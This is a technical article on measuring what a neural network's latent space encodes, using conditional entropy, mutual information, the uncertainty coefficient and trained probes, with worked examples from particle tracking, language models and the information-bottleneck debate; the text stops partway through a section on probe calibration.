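# Conditional entropy as a measure of what a network's latent space encodes

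## Entropy, conditional entropy and latent spaces

Conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how uncertain someone remains about one variable, on average, after learning the value of another. An internal layer of a trained neural network is a list of numbers without labels. Researchers use conditional entropy to measure how much information those numbers hold about a variable that people already understand, such as the momentum of a particle or the part of speech of a word.

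A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. *Tracking with Hashing* (Couthures, 2024) examines a small example from particle physics. The network's input is a single hit, a point where a particle left a signal in a detector, described by three coordinates: its distance from the beam axis, its angle around the axis and its position along it. Several layers of 1,024 numbers follow, and the last layer outputs 12 numbers. The network is trained to group hits from the same particle.

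Those 12 numbers are an example of a latent space. A latent space, written Z, is the vector of values that a network computes at a chosen layer. Z is treated as a random variable because the network's input is drawn at random from a stated population. Couthures assumes that the 12 numbers encode quantities familiar to physicists, and uses conditional entropy to look for them. Each of these quantities is a target variable, written F. A target variable has a known meaning and known values, and a researcher wants to measure its presence in the latent space.

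Conditional entropy depends on the layer, the target variable and the population of inputs, so the researcher has to fix all three before computing it. The target needs a precise definition, since "momentum" could mean one component or the overall size, and "part of speech" could mean a scheme with 13 tags or one with 16. The population is the easiest to forget because researchers often use whatever dataset is at hand, but it determines how much uncertainty about F there is before observing the layer.

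### Entropy

Claude Shannon gave the standard measure of that initial uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948. If F takes the value f with probability p(f), its entropy is

$$H(F) = -\sum_f p(f)\,\log_2 p(f)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with only one possible value has an entropy of 0. If F has n possible values, its entropy is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all n are equally likely.

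Entropy in bits can be understood by counting yes/no questions. *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Trîmbiţaş, 2012) gives the example of a variable with four values, a to d, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. Someone who asks "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?", and stops as soon as the answer is clear, also needs 1.75 questions on average. The two numbers match exactly only when every probability is a power of 1/2, as here. In general, the best questioning scheme needs an average of between H and H + 1 questions.

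Shannon proved that only the formula above, up to a choice of unit, meets three requirements. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities, and it must grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. If one choice is split into two successive choices, their uncertainties must add up, with the second weighted by how often it arises. For example, to choose among outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, one can first toss a fair coin between the first outcome and the other two (1 bit), and then, half the time, choose between the remaining two with odds of 2 to 1 (0.918 bits). The total is 1 + 0.459 = 1.459 bits, the same as the formula gives directly. Shannon put little weight on this proof, and wrote that the real justification lay in what the definitions imply.

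The additive requirement is the useful one for measuring latent spaces because it lets us split the uncertainty about F into a part that Z removes and a part that remains.

### Conditional entropy and mutual information

To find the part that stays, take all the inputs for which the latent space has one particular value z, and compute the entropy of F among those inputs alone. Then do the same for every other z and average the results, giving each z the weight of its probability:

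$$H(F|Z) = \sum_z p(z)\,H(F|Z=z) = -\sum_{z,f} p(z,f)\,\log_2 p(f|z)$$

This is the conditional entropy of F given Z. Shannon described it as "how uncertain we are of y on the average when we know x". Latent values are usually real numbers, so in practice the sum over z becomes an integral. The interpretation stays the same as long as F is discrete.

For discrete variables, the definition implies the chain rule, H(F,Z) = H(Z) + H(F|Z). The uncertainty about the pair is the uncertainty about Z plus the uncertainty about F that remains after learning Z. The definition also implies that H(F|Z) never exceeds H(F), and equals it only if F and Z are independent.

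That guarantee holds for the average over Z, but not for every individual value of Z. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives an example with two fair coins, each showing 0 or 1, where X is 1 if at least one coin shows 1 and 0 otherwise. X equals 1 three quarters of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If the first coin shows 0, X depends entirely on the second coin, and its entropy rises to 1 bit. If the first coin shows 1, X is certain and its entropy is 0. The average is 0.5 bits, below the original 0.811. Similarly, a layer of a network that is informative about F overall may have regions of its latent space where F is harder to guess than it would be without observing the layer.

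The part of the uncertainty that Z removes is the mutual information:

$$I(F;Z) = H(F) - H(F|Z) = \sum_{f,z} p(f,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f,z)}{p(f)\,p(z)}$$

The second form compares how often f and z occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Swapping F and Z leaves it unchanged, so F carries as much information about Z as Z does about F. Mutual information is zero only when F and Z are independent. It can't exceed the entropy of either one, so a latent space with only two possible values can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about anything.

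### An example with four values

Let F take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability. Its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose Z is 0 when F is 1 or 2, and 1 when F is 3 or 4.

If Z = 0, two equally likely values remain, so H(F|Z=0) = 1 bit. The same goes for Z = 1. Each value of Z turns up half the time, so

$$H(F|Z) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(F;Z) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

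Knowing Z halves the entropy of F, from 2 bits to 1. This agrees with the chain rule, H(F,Z) = H(Z) + H(F|Z). F determines Z, so the pair (F,Z) has the same 2 bits of entropy as F alone, and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

If Z indicates the wrong pair one time in ten, the four values have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 after Z = 0, and the entropy of that distribution is 1.47 bits. The mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0.53, so an error rate of 10% removes nearly half the information.

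The example also shows that mutual information depends on the population of inputs. If we keep the reliable Z but draw only inputs for which F is 1 or 2, H(F) is 1 bit. Z always equals 0, so H(F|Z) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. The network, the layer and the target variable are unchanged. A researcher with this second dataset would report that the layer holds no information about F, which would be correct for that population.

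### Curved and many-to-one relations

The correlation coefficient, a more familiar tool for relating a latent coordinate to a known variable, measures how closely the two follow a straight line, so it can miss a perfect relation that is curved. Let Z take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let F = Z². The correlation is exactly zero because the falling half of the parabola cancels the rising half. But Z determines F, so H(F|Z) = 0, and knowing Z removes all 0.918 bits of F's entropy. Couthures (2024), in *Tracking with ML*, explains this with a drawn curve that has a single y at every x. The entropy of y is therefore zero at each x, and so is the average, whatever the curve's shape.

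In the parabola, two values of Z lead to the same F, but H(F|Z) is still zero because each z leaves only one possible value of F. Knowing that F = 1, however, doesn't reveal whether Z was −1 or 1, so H(Z|F) is 2/3 of a bit. Conditional entropy therefore depends on the order of the variables, although mutual information does not.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the values, not on the values themselves. As MIT OpenCourseWare notes, mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling and works for variables that aren't numbers. That suits many target variables. Renumbering the parts of speech, for example, changes their correlation with a latent coordinate but not their mutual information with it. Correlation is enough when two variables are jointly Gaussian, which few latent spaces are guaranteed to be. In that case, if the correlation is ρ, the mutual information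 is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)), about 1.2 bits at ρ = 0.9, so either number determines the other up to the sign of ρ.

Because the measure is so general, a conditional entropy of zero establishes that some function maps Z to F but gives no information about what that function is.

### The data-processing inequality

There is a ceiling on how much any latent space can hold. Z is a function of the network's input, X, and a function of the input cannot carry more information about F than the input does:

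$$I(F;Z) \le I(F;X)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, and the proof is short. Write I(F;Z|X) = H(F|X) − H(F|X,Z) for the further uncertainty about F that Z removes for someone who already has X. This conditional mutual information is never negative. Now give someone both X and Z, one after the other. The total reduction in uncertainty about F is the same in either order, which is the chain rule for mutual information:

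$$I(F;X) + I(F;Z|X) = I(F;Z) + I(F;X|Z)$$

Z is a function of X, so it adds no information about F once X is known, and I(F;Z|X) = 0. The chain rule then gives I(F;X) = I(F;Z) + I(F;X|Z). The last term is at least zero, so I(F;Z) ≤ I(F;X), or equivalently H(F|Z) ≥ H(F|X).

The same limit applies to a trained network, because its weights are constants and Z is therefore a fixed function of X. In the tracking network, each run takes a single hit as input. The charge and momentum of a particle show in the curvature of its path, and one point has no curvature, as Couthures observes. The 12 numbers therefore can't hold more information about momentum than the position of one hit does.

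The two sides are equal when I(F;X|Z) = 0, meaning the input adds no information about F once Z is known. This happens whenever the layer is reversible, so that X can be recovered from Z. The tracking network could be reversible, since three coordinates fit easily inside 12 numbers and the theorem doesn't require the network to lose information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* about BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Different sentences almost certainly produce different vectors, so the vectors for a whole sentence carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself.

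### Probes

All of these quantities depend on true probabilities, which researchers do not know. Researchers instead have a collection of inputs with recorded values of Z and F, which they usually use to train a probe, a model trained afterwards to predict F from Z while the network stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies Z by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and converts the result into a prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing networks, also describes probes with hidden layers, which can capture relations that a linear probe misses.

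Probing studies first measured classifier accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers and reports the classification error at each layer of an image network. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues reframed probing as estimating mutual information, an interpretation that Belinkov also finds in his own 2018 work.

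Two layers with identical probe accuracy can hold different amounts of information about F. In the four-value example, the best guess at F is right half the time when Z reveals the pair. It is also right half the time when Z reveals only whether F equals 1, because the guess is always right when F is 1 and right one time in three otherwise. But the second Z leaves 1.19 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for the first, so it removes only 0.81 bits.

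Pimentel and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.61 bits for the parts of speech of English words. Using a probe, they estimated that 0.23 bits remained once BERT's vector for the word was known. By these estimates, the vectors remove about 94% of the uncertainty. If anything, an imperfect probe overestimates the remaining entropy.

A probe's score also depends on how easily the probe can extract the information. Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with its weights still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The data-processing inequality implies that the random layers cannot have added any information about the digits, so they must have rearranged what was already in the image into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily.

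## Reading the score for discrete and continuous variables

The conditional entropy of F means little unless we also know the entropy of F. If 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, the latent space removes most of the uncertainty about a variable whose entropy is 4 bits, but none about a variable whose entropy is 0.5 bits.

The uncertainty coefficient puts both cases on one scale:

$$U(F|Z) = \frac{I(F;Z)}{H(F)} = 1 - \frac{H(F|Z)}{H(F)}$$

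The coefficient is 0 when Z and F are independent and 1 when Z determines F. It has no units, so the base of the logarithm doesn't matter. Couthures calls it proficiency and proposes it as the score for the 12 numbers of the tracking network. In the earlier example with four equally likely values, the coefficient is 0.5 when Z always indicates the right pair, and 0.27 when Z indicates the wrong pair one time in ten.

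H(F) is the same for two layers of one network scored on the same inputs, so the coefficient ranks them the same way as the conditional entropy. Dividing by H(F) matters only when the targets or populations differ. Even then, the coefficient doesn't show the number of bits involved, since 0.5 means 1 bit for a 2-bit target and 5 bits for a 10-bit target.

### Dividing by both entropies

Some researchers divide by a different quantity. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, trained networks to separate collisions that produce top quarks from collisions that produce stops, the top quark's hypothetical partner particles. They wanted to know whether individual neurons had come to match variables that physicists had designed for the same task, and they scored each pair with

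$$\frac{I(F;Z)}{\sqrt{H(F)\,H(Z)}}$$

For discrete variables, this ratio reaches 1 only when F and Z determine each other, meaning they are the same variable under different labels. This makes the ratio useful for finding a neuron that duplicates a known variable.

The symmetric ratio is less suited to searching a latent space for information. In the earlier parabola, F = Z², the uncertainty coefficient is 1, but the symmetric ratio is 0.76 because the sign of Z can't be recovered from F. The gap widens as the latent space holds more information. Suppose Z consists of ten independent fair bits, one of which is F. Z determines F, so the uncertainty coefficient is still 1, but the other nine bits raise H(Z) to 10 bits and lower the symmetric ratio to 1/√10, or about 0.32.

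For the question of how much of F one can recover from Z, the uncertainty coefficient is the better choice.

### Targets that hardly vary

Both ratios become unstable when F is nearly constant. If F marks a detector fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 inputs, its entropy is only 0.0114 bits. An error of 0.005 bits in the estimate of H(F|Z) then changes the uncertainty coefficient by 0.44, compared with 0.0025 for a target with 2 bits of entropy.

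The denominator, H(F), is also hard to estimate. A dataset of 2,000 inputs contains two faults on average, but it can easily contain one or four, and the estimated entropy is more than three times as high with four faults as with one. About one such dataset in seven contains no faults, so H(F) is zero and the coefficient is undefined (0/0).

When faults are rare, the researcher should report the mutual information in bits and the number of faulty cases, and treat the ratio with caution. Sampling equal numbers of faulty and normal inputs raises H(F) to 1 bit and makes the ratio more stable, but the score then applies to the balanced population, not the original one.

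### Differential entropy

Many physical targets, such as momentum, are continuous, and the sum in Shannon's formula no longer works for them. Shannon replaced the sum with an integral over the probability density p(f):

$$h(F) = -\int p(f)\,\log_2 p(f)\,df$$

The entropy of a continuous variable is called differential entropy, and unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, it can be negative. For example, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 has a density of 2 everywhere in that interval, so its differential entropy is −log₂ 2 = −1 bit. A negative value can't be interpreted as a number of yes/no questions.

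The value also depends on the unit of F. Multiplying F by a constant a adds log₂|a| to h(F), so converting a momentum from GeV to MeV adds almost 10 bits. As Couthures notes, the formula isn't dimensionally correct, because a density has units of 1/F and a logarithm can only be taken of a number without units.

Mutual information does not have this problem, because it is the difference h(F) − h(F|Z) and a change of unit adds the same constant to both terms. Its invariance under one-to-one relabelling also holds for continuous variables, as Foresti, Franzese and colleagues note in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026). Replacing a momentum with its logarithm therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged, as does any reversible stretching or bending of the latent space.

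The uncertainty coefficient isn't meaningful when computed with differential entropy, because its value depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2 metre, and Z carries 0.74 bits about it. In metres, the differential entropy is −1 bit and the coefficient is −0.74. In centimetres, the differential entropy is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits and the coefficient is 0.13. In units of half a metre, the differential entropy is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

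### Quantisation and Jaynes's correction

An obvious repair is to cut the range of F into bins of width Δ and treat the bin number as a discrete target. This is quantisation. A narrow bin around f has a probability of about p(f)Δ, and putting that into Shannon's sum gives

$$H(F_\Delta) \approx h(F) - \log_2 \Delta$$

The length between 0 and 1/2 metre fills four bins of width Δ = 1/8 metre, so its binned entropy is 2 bits. This matches the differential entropy minus log₂ Δ, which is −1 + 3. Couthures uses the same relation in reverse, adding log₂ Δ to the entropy of a histogram to get the differential entropy.

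Binning F makes the entropy positive and independent of F's unit, provided you convert the bin width along with F when you change units. But each halving of the bin width adds about one bit, without limit. At perfect precision, the entropy of a continuous variable is infinite, because specifying its exact value takes infinitely many digits.

Edwin Jaynes, a physicist, traced the trouble to the way Shannon had swapped the sum for an integral without taking a limit. Jaynes placed N points along the range of F, with a density m(f) that need not be uniform, and let N grow. The gap between neighbouring points near f is 1/(N m(f)), so each point receives a probability of about p(f)/(N m(f)), and the entropy tends to

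$$\log_2 N - \int p(f)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f)}{m(f)}\,df$$

Jaynes dropped the first term, which goes to infinity. The remaining term, including its minus sign, is his limiting density of discrete points. Without the minus sign, the integral is the relative entropy between p and m, which is never negative. Changing the unit rescales p and m together, so their ratio stays the same. If m is uniform from 0 to 1 metre, the relative entropy of the length above is 1 bit whether the length is measured in metres or centimetres, because the length occupies half of the reference range.

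Jaynes's correction gives continuous entropy a consistent meaning, but it doesn't supply a good denominator for the uncertainty coefficient. Someone has to choose m, and if m matches the distribution of F, the relative entropy is zero and the ratio is infinite. Keeping the log₂ N term avoids this, but then the result depends on N, which plays the same role as the bin width.

### A Gaussian target at several bin widths

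The Gaussian case shows how much the bin width matters. Let F and Z be single numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution and a correlation of ρ. If F has a standard deviation of σ, then

$$h(F) = \tfrac12 \log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2), \qquad h(F|Z) = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\big)$$

The second formula holds because F is still Gaussian once Z is known, with its variance multiplied by 1 − ρ². Subtracting the conditional entropy from the entropy of F gives the mutual information stated earlier, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.8 that is −½ log₂(1 − 0.64), or 0.74 bits.

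Now divide F into bins and leave Z as it is:

| Bin width, in standard deviations of F | Entropy of binned F (bits) | Mutual information with Z (bits) | Uncertainty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 5.37 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 8.69 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

The mutual information settles at 0.74 bits once the bins are fairly narrow. As they narrow further, the uncertainty coefficient keeps falling towards zero, although neither the latent space nor its relation to F has changed. Narrower bins increase the entropy in the denominator by recording F in finer detail, and Z carries no information about that extra detail. Even a latent coordinate with a correlation of 0.999 with F scores only 0.52 at the narrowest bin width in the table.

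A coefficient of 0.08 for a continuous target may therefore describe a weak latent space or just a fine histogram.

### Converting R² into bits

Researchers who predict a continuous target usually report R², the share of its variance that the prediction explains. In the Gaussian case with a single latent coordinate, R² is ρ², so

$$I(F;Z) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

An R² of 0.64 corresponds to 0.74 bits, 0.9 to 1.66 bits and 0.99 to 3.32 bits. Each further bit halves the typical error. The same formula holds when Z is a vector, if R² comes from the best linear prediction using all of Z's coordinates. It is the single-target case of the determinant formula that Foresti and colleagues list for Gaussian vectors, ½ log₂(det Σ_F det Σ_Z / det Σ_{F,Z}), where each Σ is a covariance matrix.

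The equality requires F and Z to be jointly Gaussian. If only F is Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound. Any prediction of F from Z, linear or not, has a mean squared error of (1 − R²)σ². A Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so h(F|Z) is at most ½ log₂(2πe σ²(1 − R²)). Subtracting this from h(F) shows that Z carries at least as many bits about F as the formula gives. Z can carry many more if the relation is curved and the prediction is linear.

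If F isn't Gaussian, the formula can overstate the information. Suppose F is a fair coin with values −1 and 1, and Z is F plus a little noise, so that R² is 0.99. The formula gives 3.32 bits, but the coin has only 1 bit of entropy. The error is smaller for continuous targets with simple distributions. If F is uniform over an interval, subtracting 0.25 bits restores a valid lower bound.

Ranking the values of F and replacing each with the value at the same rank in a Gaussian distribution also avoids the problem for any continuous target. The replacement is one-to-one, so the mutual information stays the same. An R² for the new variable then gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information, as long as the R² is accurate on fresh data.

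### What to report

For a discrete target, it is useful to report H(F), H(F|Z), the uncertainty coefficient and a description of the population. Readers can then convert between bits and fractions of H(F), and can spot a target that hardly varies.

For a continuous target, the main score should be the mutual information in bits, together with the prediction error in the target's own units. At a correlation of 0.8, the remaining error is 0.6 standard deviations of F, which a physicist can judge more easily than 0.74 bits. If a share is needed, the bin width should come from outside the calculation, such as from the detector's resolution or the precision the application requires. The width must be the same for every layer and network compared, and should be reported with the score. A quick check is to repeat the calculation at half the width. The mutual information should barely change, while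 the binned entropy should rise by about one bit.

Comparing the coefficients of two continuous targets is harder to justify. If a momentum is divided into 20 bins and an angle into 200, their coefficients have different denominators for reasons unrelated to the network.

### Infinite mutual information in deterministic networks

So far, Z has carried finite information about a continuous F because the relation between them was noisy. A trained network usually adds no noise, so the input X fixes the latent value. Then H(Z|X) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(Z). If Z is continuous, this entropy is infinite because, as above, narrower bins always reveal more digits. This is the limit of the Gaussian formula as ρ approaches 1.

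Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input distribution has a continuous part and the network applies a smooth, strictly increasing function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, after each layer. The proof also covers the leaky ReLU, a function with two straight pieces that both slope upwards, and layers wider than the input, whose values fill only a thin surface within the latent space. It does not cover the ordinary ReLU, because that function turns every negative number into zero and can merge different inputs.

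Treating the dataset as the whole population doesn't help much. A dataset of N distinct, equally likely inputs has an entropy of log₂ N bits. Almost any choice of weights maps distinct inputs to distinct latent values, so I(X;Z) is log₂ N before, during and after training.

These results concern information about the input. Amjad and Geiger note that for a discrete target, I(F;Z) is finite because it can't exceed H(F). For a continuous target, it is sure to be finite only if the input leaves some uncertainty about the target. A particle's true momentum usually meets this condition, since measured hits determine it only approximately. A hit's distance from the beam axis does not, because it is one of the tracking network's three inputs. If that distance can be recovered exactly from the latent space, the mutual information is infinite and the uncertainty coefficient is 1 at every bin width.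 On a real computer the mutual information is finite, but only because a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, so its value reflects the number format.

### What binning and added noise measure

To get a finite value, researchers usually bin the latent coordinates or calculate the information as if someone had added noise to them. With independent noise ε, the quantity becomes

$$I(X;Z+\varepsilon) = h(Z+\varepsilon) - h(\varepsilon)$$

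This is finite and roughly equals the logarithm of the number of latent points that one can still tell apart through the noise. The noise width plays the same role as bin width.

Both methods depend on distances in the latent space, but true mutual information does not. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes, each of which forms a cluster in a two-dimensional latent space. With bins wider than a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters, the estimated information about the class is 2 bits, which is correct. With much wider bins, most points share one bin and the estimate is close to zero, although the exact latent values still determine the class. With very narrow bins, nearly every point has its own bin, so the estimate is about log₂ 512 = 9 bits for the input and again 2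 bits for the class.

The last case can mislead anyone measuring a target variable. If every point has its own bin, randomly assigned labels would also appear fully encoded. This is an extreme form of the bias that histograms have.

Shrinking the whole latent space by a factor of ten has the same effect as making the bins ten times wider. The true mutual information doesn't change, because the shrinking is reversible, but the binned estimate can fall sharply. Geiger also warns that such estimates need not obey the data-processing inequality, so a later layer can appear to contain more information than an earlier one. The bins therefore need to scale with the spread of the latent values, and even then the score partly reflects the geometry of the latent space.

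### The information-bottleneck dispute

The distinction between discrete and continuous variables was central to a long argument about how networks learn. The information-bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues applied to deep networks from 2015, holds that a good layer keeps the information in the input that helps predict the correct label and discards the rest. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that during training, layers first gain information about the label in a fitting phase, then lose information about the input in a longer compression phase. They argued that this compression explains why networks generalise, or perform well on new inputs.

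Their network was small, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, tanh activations and 4,096 possible inputs. They divided each neuron's range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins up to the largest value that occurred in training, the compression disappeared.

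Saxe and colleagues explained the difference between tanh and ReLU networks with a single hidden neuron. They passed a Gaussian input through a weight and then through tanh, and divided the output into 30 bins. As the weight grows from zero, the output spreads over more bins and the binned information rises. At larger weights, tanh pushes nearly all outputs close to −1 or 1, into the two end bins, and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. The true mutual information is infinite for any nonzero weight. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading as the weight grows. Tanh networks also showed compression when trained on the full dataset at every step, which counts against the information bottleneck theory's claim that the randomness of ordinary training causes compression.

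Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics had estimated the information incorrectly, and showed a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression. A better estimator couldn't settle the dispute, because the quantity both sides wanted to estimate was infinite or constant.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this by recalculating the curves for the original network with progressively smaller bins. The curves flattened out at 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely inputs. They then built networks that add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and a property of the network rather than of the binning. Small amounts of noise hardly affected a network that reads handwritten digits, which made about 50 errors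 on the validation images without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

In the noisy version of the tanh network, the information rose and then fell. It fell when inputs of the same class moved closer together in the latent space and the noise made them hard to tell apart. A constraint on the weights that prevented this clustering also removed the compression, and the constrained network was 98% accurate on new inputs, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier binned curves had reflected clustering, and that compression and generalisation may not be causally connected.

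The original observation still has value, since clustering is a real change in the network. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, tested for compression by training networks whose neurons could take only 256 values, which let them calculate the mutual information exactly, without binning the values afterwards. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU. Both camps were therefore partly right, because compression can occur without a measurement error, and some networks learn without compression in their hidden layers.

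Results for larger networks remain mixed. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's table of studies, six observed compression, five did not and nine had inconsistent results. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still lists findings for and against compression, including a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a large image network.

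## Estimating conditional entropy with a trained probe

Binning and added noise both alter the latent space before it is measured, whereas a probe uses the latent values as they are. If F is discrete, the probe's average log loss on new data estimates H(F|Z), and any imperfection in the probe raises the expected loss above H(F|Z).

### The procedure

1. Run the network on inputs from the stated population and record Z and F for each input.
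2. Split the pairs into training, validation and test sets. Keep related pairs, such as hits from the same particle, in the same set.
3. Train several probes on the training set. Each must output a probability for every possible value of F, and these must sum to 1. Use the loss on the validation set to decide when to stop training and which probe to keep.
4. Run the chosen probe on the test set. Its log loss on a pair is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual value of F. Average this over all test pairs.
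5. Subtract the average from H(F) to estimate the mutual information.

A probe that gives the actual value a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on that pair, and one that gives it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Most machine-learning software uses natural logarithms, so dividing its losses by ln 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits.

Pimentel and colleagues followed this procedure to get the 0.23 bits quoted earlier for English parts of speech. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with random depths, widths and other settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and reported its test loss.

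The inputs should be new to the network as well as to the probe. A network trained to predict F may have memorised F for its own training inputs, so its latent space can be more informative about those inputs than about new ones.

### Why the expected loss is an upper bound

Let p(f|z) be the true probability of f given z, and q(f|z) the probability that the probe outputs. The expected log loss, also called the cross-entropy, is

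$$L(q) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(F|Z)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting log₂ p(F|Z) inside the average gives

$$L(q) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(F|Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(F|Z)}{q(F|Z)}\right]$$

The first term is H(F|Z). The second is the average over Z of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the relative entropy from the previous section:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_f p(f)\,\log_2\frac{p(f)}{q(f)}$$

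The KL divergence measures the extra loss from using the probabilities q when the true ones are p. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, and so

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_f p(f)\ln\frac{q(f)}{p(f)} \le \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_f \big(q(f) - p(f)\big) \le 0$$

It is zero only when q equals p. Therefore

$$L(q) \ge H(F|Z), \qquad I(F;Z) \ge H(F) - L(q)$$

The bound holds for every probe, however badly trained. A better probe makes it tighter, which is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available. Other researchers prefer small probes because they want to know how easily F can be extracted.

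Because the probe's expected loss is only an upper bound on the conditional entropy, a low loss establishes that the information is present, but a high loss may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe failed to find it.

Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017) made early use of the method in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*. They trained networks to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. The code had two parts: "content", shared by all images in a group, and "style", which could differ within the group. Each group contained handwritten images of the same digit or photographs of the same person. To check the separation, they trained a small neural network classifier to predict the digit or person from each part, using only images that the main network had not seen in training. They proved the cross-entropy bound and reported the classifier's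 test loss as "Conditional entropy in bits".

The content code was about as informative as the code of an ordinary network of the same type, and the style code was uninformative. The bound directly supports the first finding, but the second depends on the classifier being good enough, since a stronger one might have found the digit or the person in the style code.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar pair of results for vision transformers, which divide each image into patches. Huang and colleagues tested whether the latent space encodes which features belong together, for example that a scene contains a blue circle and a red square rather than a red circle and a blue square. Their probes predicted whether each possible object was present. The vectors for all the patches together contained almost all of this information, while a single vector that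 summarises the whole image contained less than half. A low loss is enough to establish the first result. The second is less certain because a better probe might extract more information, although Huang and colleagues tried several kinds, including linear, quadratic and deep ones.

A list of 20 yes/no entries has more than a million possible values, too many for one probe to learn each separately. Huang and colleagues trained one probe per entry, giving each one Z and the correct values of all earlier entries. By the chain rule, the sum of the losses is an upper bound on the conditional entropy of the whole list. Without the earlier entries, the sum would still be an upper bound, but a looser one. For example, if two entries always agree, the sum would count the same uncertainty twice.

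### Calibration and accuracy

Suppose F is a fair coin and Z matches F nine times in ten. Whatever the value of Z, the likelier value of F has a probability of 0.9, so H(F|Z) is 0.469 bits and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Four probes all pick the likelier value, but with different confidence:

| Probability given to the likelier value | Accuracy | Expected log loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Estimated information (bits) |
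|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.522 | 0.053 | 0.478 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 1.329 | 0.860 | −0.329 |

If a probe outputs 0.8 and is right 90% of the time, its average loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.522 bits. A probe that outputs 0.99 has a slightly lower loss on the 90% of cases where it is right, but a loss of 6.6 bits whenever it is wrong.

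A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the values actually occur. For instance, in the cases where it gives a value a probability of 0.8, that value should occur 80% of the time. Only the 0.9 probe in the table is calibrated.

Miscalibration is often easy to correct. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant chosen on the validation set. The 0.99 probe gives log-odds of ln 99 = 4.60, and the correct value is ln 9 = 2.20, so dividing by 2.09 removes the error. The probe's guesses and accuracy stay the same, but its estimate of the information rises from 0.323 to 0.531 bits.

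Calibration isn't enough, however. A probe that ignores Z and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in this example, and its loss is 1 bit. To separate the two problems, let Q be the probabilities that the probe outputs for a given input. Applying the earlier identity to Q in place of Z gives

$$L(q) = H(F|Q) + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(\cdot|Q)\,\|\,Q\big)\big]$$

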